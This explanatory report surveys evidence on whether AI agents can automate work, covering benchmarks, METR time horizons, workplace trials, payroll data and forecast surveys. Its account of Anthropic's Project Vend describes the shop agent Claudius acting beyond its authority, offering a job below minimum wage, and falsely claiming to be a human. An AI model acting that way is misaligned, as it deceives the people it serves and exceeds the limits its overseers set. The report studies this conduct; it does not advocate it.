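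In GDPval, experts compare an AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call a tie. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The article gives no overall score, so an employer cannot tell from the gain how close either model is to a professional.

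GDPval-AA, a separate version from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models ratings like those of chess players. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* gives 1,846 for Opus 5.5 and 1,735 for Fable 5.1 on the second edition. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 111 points would mean that Opus 5.5 wins about 65% of direct comparisons. In the first edition, an AI judge compared models only with one another, so even a very high rating did not show whether a model had surpassed human professionals.

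Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor. The average task takes an expert about two hours. In one, the agent has to work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. It must find what it needs in a file system that also holds another client's papers and privacy laws from other jurisdictions. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. Mercor had used language models to help make the tasks harder, so 30% is probably not the share of ordinary banking or legal tasks that the model could have done.

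OSWorld 2.0 tests a more basic skill, operating a computer's programs, which an agent needs in almost any office job. According to SmarterX, the company behind a podcast on AI in business, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the test's offline tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the partial score in TheAgentCompany, this one gives credit for unfinished work, and such scores can be far higher than the share of tasks completed. For example, on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, which covers 122 professional tasks, the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of only 45.9%. SmarterX cautions that OpenAI's results come from controlled tests and do not show that Astra can reliably handle every company's work.

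### The trouble with self-contained tasks

Brand and Burnham argued that even a perfect score on RLI, GDPval or APEX-Agents would not show that AI could automate a whole job. In each test the agent receives one fixed request and returns one set of files. It cannot ask what the client meant or show a draft halfway through. RLI and GDPval also supply the information the agent needs and cannot look up on the web, with little else to sort through. An employee has to find out which of the firm's policies apply and which old spreadsheet is the right one, often while doing several other things. APEX-Agents includes some of this mess, but its tasks are also separate from the company's wider plans.

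Brand and Burnham therefore expected that high-scoring agents would alter jobs rather than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers had begun to do with coding agents. They still thought progress on the tests would correlate with agents' real usefulness, but "more as assistants for performing isolated tasks than drop-in replacements for entire jobs".

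Their argument is strongest for employees. Freelancers often receive a brief and return a file, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge, so RLI is closer to a whole job for them than GDPval is for an account manager. A firm might divide an employee's job into self-contained tasks and give each to an agent, but somebody would still have to divide the job, supply the right files and check that the pieces fit together. People who do this keep part of the job, and an agent that does it would need to be tested on that work too.

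Epoch AI later built a test from its own staff's regular work, which was closer to what Brand and Burnham wanted. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require the agent to gather context and use tools. Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six newer models, none of which met Epoch's standard for an employee.

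This is the most direct evidence among these tests on whether a current agent could take over somebody's duties, but it comes from one research institute whose staff set and marked the work. The 65% figure may also overstate how much work an agent saves. If a research plan meets two-thirds of the requirements, a colleague still has to find out which third is missing, and that can take nearly as long as writing the plan. By comparison, when the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task he gave it. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

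### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It starts by finding out how long each task takes skilled people, mostly by having them do it. The tasks are largely software work, from fixes that take minutes to projects that take many hours. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR records which attempts succeed. Agents usually do well on the short tasks and worse on the long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to each agent's results:

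chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours may finish a task that takes a person five hours in twenty minutes, but it will fail at such tasks about half the time.

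A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An employer who could tolerate failure half the time might give it most of a day's work at once, but one who needed it to succeed four times in five would have to stop at tasks of less than half an hour. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, and if the curve held beyond them, the 95% horizon would be under two minutes. That last estimate is unreliable because there is little data on that part of the curve, but work such as payroll would need a success rate above 95%.

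Progress also looks different at the two levels. In August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A few months later, Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% figure but added only two minutes to the 80% figure. It succeeded at more of the long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That was a great advance for somebody who wants to know what is possible, but hardly any for somebody deciding whether to stop checking the work.

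Doublings of a model's time horizon also do not all represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. He found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, and that difficulty then rose with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both lie near the upper end of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the fitted curve can move the estimate by many minutes.

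By 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the strongest models reliably. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. When an agent completes nearly all of them, its results on two or three of the longest tasks can change the estimate by many hours. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it could give only "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Longer tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to spend weeks doing them to establish how long they take a human.

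In September, METR (2026) also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to judge whether it would greatly speed up Anthropic's research. One task was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

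Second-hand accounts give some of its findings. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new set of tasks includes much longer ones, and METR estimated how long people would take on these. Faisal also reported that no model reached the required standard on work that requires judgement rather than an answer a program can check. If these accounts are right, the 16-hour ceiling no longer applies to software work, but the longest measurements depend partly on METR's time estimates.

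### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks might be so much harder because small risks build up. If steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right with probability p completes n of them with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of success is about 37% over a hundred steps and about one in 23,000 over a thousand. To succeed at 80% of hundred-step jobs, it would have to get 99.78% of steps right, which means cutting its errors from one in a hundred to about one in 450.

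But a mistake makes the task fail only if nobody corrects it. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A modest improvement in catching errors could therefore bring a sudden improvement in long tasks.

METR's figures also give some reason to doubt the simple calculation. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, their 80% horizons would be about a third of their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but the actual figure was 27. The model failed more of the short tasks, and completed more of the long ones, than it would have at a constant failure rate. Probably some short tasks required something it could not do, and some long ones were easy for it throughout.

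Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the early failures on RLI to agents that could not check and fix their work, especially where checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety later added the second agent because agents tended to be too optimistic about what they had produced, and this helped. But AI checking can still go badly wrong, as the Center found when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers had adjusted the judge so that it matched the human acceptance rate on earlier models. Yet it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, when people had accepted 6.25%.

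Even if the AI judge passed every deliverable that people accepted, people had rejected nearly two-thirds of those it passed. It ranked the models in almost the right order, so it would still be useful for comparing them, but it would be a poor choice as the only check on a worker. The Center attributes the errors to agents' weakness at using professional software, which they need to open the files and check them properly. An agent that cannot see that its 3D model is malformed will not repair it on the tenth inspection either, because errors of this kind are not independent and repeating the check does not remove them.

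### Why the tests disagree

In February 2026 the three tests that Brand and Burnham compared gave very different impressions of models from roughly the same period:

| Test | Who set the tasks | Average human time | Who judged | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Freelancers, from past projects | 29 hours | People | 4% |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | People | 74% |
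| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | An AI, from a list of facts | 30% |

Task length does not explain this, since the two-hour tasks were much harder for AI than the seven-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety also looked for a time horizon within RLI and found none, because the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. METR's curve seems to describe software work reasonably well, but a model with a one-week horizon on software cannot necessarily do a week of design work.

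The type of output matters more. Most GDPval tasks produce a document or a spreadsheet, and language models work best with text. Most RLI projects produce visual or audio work, and until recently the agents had to make it with unsuitable tools. Brand and Burnham pointed out that Photoshop and Fusion 360, a widely used design program, did not run on the agents' system. Some of the low scores therefore came from the scaffold, and a better scaffold could raise them without any change in the model's common sense.

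The amount of detail in the task description may matter too. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggested that GDPval's detailed instructions make it easier than RLI, which uses the vaguer descriptions that freelancers get. This is probably part of the explanation, though the RLI team checked that each brief contained everything needed to finish the project. The briefs mainly leave matters of taste open. For example, a request for a "sleek" charging case for earbuds gives the designer very little information, but a professional knows roughly what the client will like.

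None of these tests took place in a real workplace, and evidence from inside companies may differ again. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He found that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. He blames the tests' bias towards clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, and credits METR with trying to correct it.

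Naam's evidence is closer to the work that matters, but it has its own bias because employees choose what to give an agent. If they hand over harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, success rates on tasks of a given length can stay level or even fall. A fixed test avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but it leaves out the people who decide what the tasks should be.

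## Trials in firms and records of use and employment

Evidence from AI agents working inside real organisations is messier than a test score but closer to what an employer would get, because colleagues have to review the work and customers have to want the result. Most of this evidence concerns programming, where AI has greatly increased the amount of code people produce but has had a much smaller effect on the software they release. Payroll records also show employment weakening among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about the cause.

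### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude, at first Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, built the hardware and software and stocked the shelves. The agent, named Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It quickly found sellers of unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk. But it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius if it were going into the vending business.

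Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with better tools and newer models (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5). Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, check suppliers' websites and take payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Some of the most effective changes were procedural. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then instructed it to check both before replying. After that, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were realistic. Anthropic also gave custom clothing and other branded goods to a second agent, Clothius, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

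Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic created a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic notes that they ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a problem for any firm that plans to have copies of one model supervise each other.

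Several of Claudius's mistakes suggest that it lacked the common sense expected of a new shop assistant. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, it offered to message the thieves, though nobody had identified them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on the chief executive agent's name, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and eventually announced that a colleague called Mihir was the actual chief executive. The best-known mistake is weaker evidence of a lack of common sense, because it involved a law that few adults know. Both agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

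Anthropic suspects that many of these errors came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as friends. Firmer instructions reduced the problem, though staff had also tired of asking for discounts. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the division of work over the same months, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

A case like this is good for finding mistakes that a test designer would not think of, but it cannot show how often they would happen in an ordinary shop, where fewer customers try to trick the shopkeeper. People also delivered the goods and got the agents out of trouble, so even the profitable version did not work alone. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco with an AI shopkeeper, a $100,000 starting budget and a three-year lease.

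### Programmers with and without AI

To find out whether AI causes a change in output, researchers need to compare similar work done with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR made this comparison with 16 programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on the tasks where it helps most, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

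When METR timed programmers, their tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those tools are now long out of date, but the difference between the programmers' estimates and METR's timings is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains.

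METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One held back tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably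 made people more selective. The missing people and tasks are probably those that benefit most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than its estimate, but it can't tell by how much.

Surveys do not require withholding AI from anyone, but they rely on people's own estimates, which can be self-deceiving. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. The first trial found a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The two results are not directly comparable, because the survey asked about value rather than speed and covered different people, but METR itself doubts the size of the reported gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

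A newer design avoids the problem of people's reluctance to work without AI by giving it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All of them had eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster, so nobody could pick a convenient task. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot on one well-defined task, and it compared two models, so it does not measure how much either one helps compared with no AI.

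### Why more code does not mean as many more products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company-wide records, without random assignment, to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking, and it is merged when the changes are added to the main code.

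The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. Because some of that rise might have happened without AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with use. Two other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, but He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI probably raised output at this firm, but by how much is uncertain.

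Setting a target can encourage people to game it, for example by splitting one change into several. He et al. found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The firm was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit how much each developer could use the tools. He et al. therefore regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

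People had trouble keeping up with the extra code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical human reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But this measure misses faults that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

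Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on a task alone. The effect shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product:

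| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work that the extra code cannot replace, such as deciding what to build, checking that the parts fit together and preparing the release. Review then becomes a bottleneck, limiting total output however fast the code arrives. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between code and this human work, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and values above one would mean that they replace each other fairly easily.

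A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit is. Suppose that code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally at one stage, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only about 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, and other weights would raise or lower the ceiling but not remove it. Further gains require people to do more of the remaining work or AI to take it over, as AI partly did with review at the firm He and colleagues studied.

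The number of releases could understate the benefit, since each release may now contain more, so Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though barely on one of the four. However, total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains could be.

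### Agents doing research

Human judgement may be an even tighter limit when nobody can specify the product in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two unpublished papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent received each paper's research question but not the paper, and those authors graded what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle.

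The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate compute credits. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, granted a 24-hour extension and asked for a more readable draft, but they did none of the engineering.

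Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

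An AI reviewer had already told the agents about many of the faults, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a different approach. An agent on a long task therefore has to recognise which mistakes are fatal, as well as notice them. A human researcher with a week left and half the money unspent would probably see that there was time to start again.

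Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw similar failures, so the first scaffold was probably not the main cause. Stronger models have since appeared, and they plan to test some of them. They also acknowledge that much of the work at a frontier developer may be improving a known score, which agents already do much better.

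### What the developers report about themselves

Frontier developers use their own agents more heavily than almost anyone else, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the developers' accounts of that use. According to Mint, Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its public share offering that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures are Anthropic's own counts, in a document meant to attract investors, and no outside body has published a check of them.

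Even if the figures are exact, they measure the volume of code. A 90% share could mean that people write as much as before and AI adds nine times as much, or that the total is unchanged and people now write a tenth of it. At the firm He and colleagues studied, AI also produced about 90% of pull requests by the end, while the number per developer roughly doubled. The 45-fold increase is more informative about quantity, but Demirer and colleagues found that a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only 30% more releases.

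METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 assessing how fast Anthropic's models are improving, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the models' scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

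In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Employees also told METR that AI advanced research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

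The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and fall to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and agents may be improving more slowly at the kind of research that Kirgis and colleagues studied. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate, and its estimate is the best available.

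The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress". OpenAI's statement includes no figure that an outsider could check.

### Adoption and employment in the wider economy

Economy-wide records avoid the problem of relying on one enthusiastic firm. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) brings together surveys of AI use, payroll data and measures of growth. The surveys show that more people now use AI at work and in private life, though some recent results show a fall in use at work. Firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI widely, with American firms ahead. But a firm can count as a user even if its staff only ask a chatbot to draft letters, so adoption rates do not measure how much work agents do.

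The lab also tracks 12 signs of what it calls transformation, meaning explosive growth driven by AI as machines replace labour. In May 2026 it found no evidence in seven of them, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of the strong signs is the rising share of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. That share has been rising for a long time, so AI need not be the cause. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain, has stayed near recent levels. If agents were already doing much of the economy's work at low cost, productivity growth should have started to rise.

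Young workers may be the exception. The lab follows 25,000 firms over five years using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. It ranks more than 730 occupations by how far AI could affect their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2.0% a year. Those rates would amount to a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7% by April 2026. Employment fell substantially among young software developers and customer service workers, and rose among young home health aides.

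For workers of all ages the difference is small, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample in 2022. The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it misses young people who found work at a start-up.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a 2026 paper by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who found that young people's share of hiring had fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could explain the pattern. The two are hard to separate because jobs done on a computer tend to be exposed to both. Firms whose staff work from home may also find it harder to train beginners, and so prefer experienced workers.

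Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, the economists who first reported the gap, say that it remains after they account for remote work and interest rates and exclude technology companies. Brynjolfsson also directs the Stanford lab, so its summary of the dispute is not neutral, though it includes the contrary findings. Young people's employment also fell more in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude than in those where they work with it. This fits the AI explanation, but work that is easy to delegate to AI may also be easy to send to contractors abroad.

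Comparing firms should help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, since remote work alone would not make employers that use AI cut more junior jobs than similar employers that don't. But the results conflict. In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but no connection with whether the employer encouraged staff to use AI.

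The timing is also inconclusive. In late 2022 no agent could take over a junior employee's duties, and two years later the best one still failed most of the tasks in TheAgentCompany. Agents therefore can't explain the early part of the decline, though chatbots or employers' expectations might. The gap has widened since Brynjolfsson and his colleagues first reported it, while agents have improved quickly. This makes AI a somewhat more likely explanation for the recent part of the decline, but firms still adjusting to remote work could produce the same trend.

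## Surveys and forecasts of when most work could be automated

Forecasts of when AI could do most work range from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of that spread exists because forecasters are predicting different events, so an early date and a late one may not conflict. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded, and past forecasts have been both too early and too late.

### Asking AI researchers

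Katja Grace led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI publications, describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and pays people to take part. About 15% responded in 2023.

For the latest round, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the agents in the tests above existed.

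With a response rate this low, the result could be badly wrong if people who expect rapid progress are more likely to answer. The known biases are fairly small, and not all of them make the forecast earlier. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia responded less often, and they expected HLMI earlier. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less. This may make the dates later. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier developers. However, people who choose a career in AI may be too optimistic about it.

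Each researcher gives either probabilities for three fixed years or years for three fixed probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50% as the headline. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The headline year is not one that a typical respondent named. For example, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50% and the headline would be 2042, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

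| Survey | Researchers | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

### Two questions, 56 years apart

The latest survey's forecast for full automation of labour is 56 years later than its forecast for HLMI. HLMI covers every task and full automation covers every occupation, so full automation should follow HLMI almost immediately. The survey assigns its questions at random, so the people answering each one should have similar views on average, and the gap must come mainly from the questions themselves.

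Taken literally, the answers describe a strange future. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Grace and colleagues considered two plausible explanations, physical work and employers' likely behaviour, but both mean that many respondents answered a different question from the one they were asked. The phrase "every task" may also prompt researchers to think about the technology, and "every occupation" to think about surgeons, judges and everything that could go wrong.

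Researchers evidently have no settled date in mind and work one out from the wording of the question, so anyone who cites 2042 for HLMI as the experts' view should also cite 2098 for full automation. Changes between survey rounds are more informative because the wording has stayed almost identical. Since 2022, the forecast for HLMI has moved 18 years earlier and the one for full automation 66 years earlier, so respondents' views have shifted a good deal, even if neither date means much by itself.

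Specialists also mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes HLMI in this comparison as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a far lower standard than the definition given to Grace's respondents.

### What other forecasters are dating

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The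 superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI happens at all. Multiplying it by the panel's 80% chance that AGI does happen gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, though this is a rough calculation because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that matched the average employee in most office jobs would not qualify, so human-level agentic labour could arrive well before this kind of AGI.

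The panel's practice of asking panelists to predict what the panel will conclude has caused confusion. In 2025 one question asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios, and the institute initially reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The two can differ, since someone who expects 60% of the panel to choose slow progress may be nearly certain that it will be the most popular choice. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

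Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gave earlier dates. In late July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each is defined by a list of tests. The weaker list includes Winograd schemas, a school mathematics exam, an old video game and a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. The stronger list includes a harder Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car. Neither list tests whether a system can hold a job, and difficulty handling small parts could delay the second date without affecting office work.

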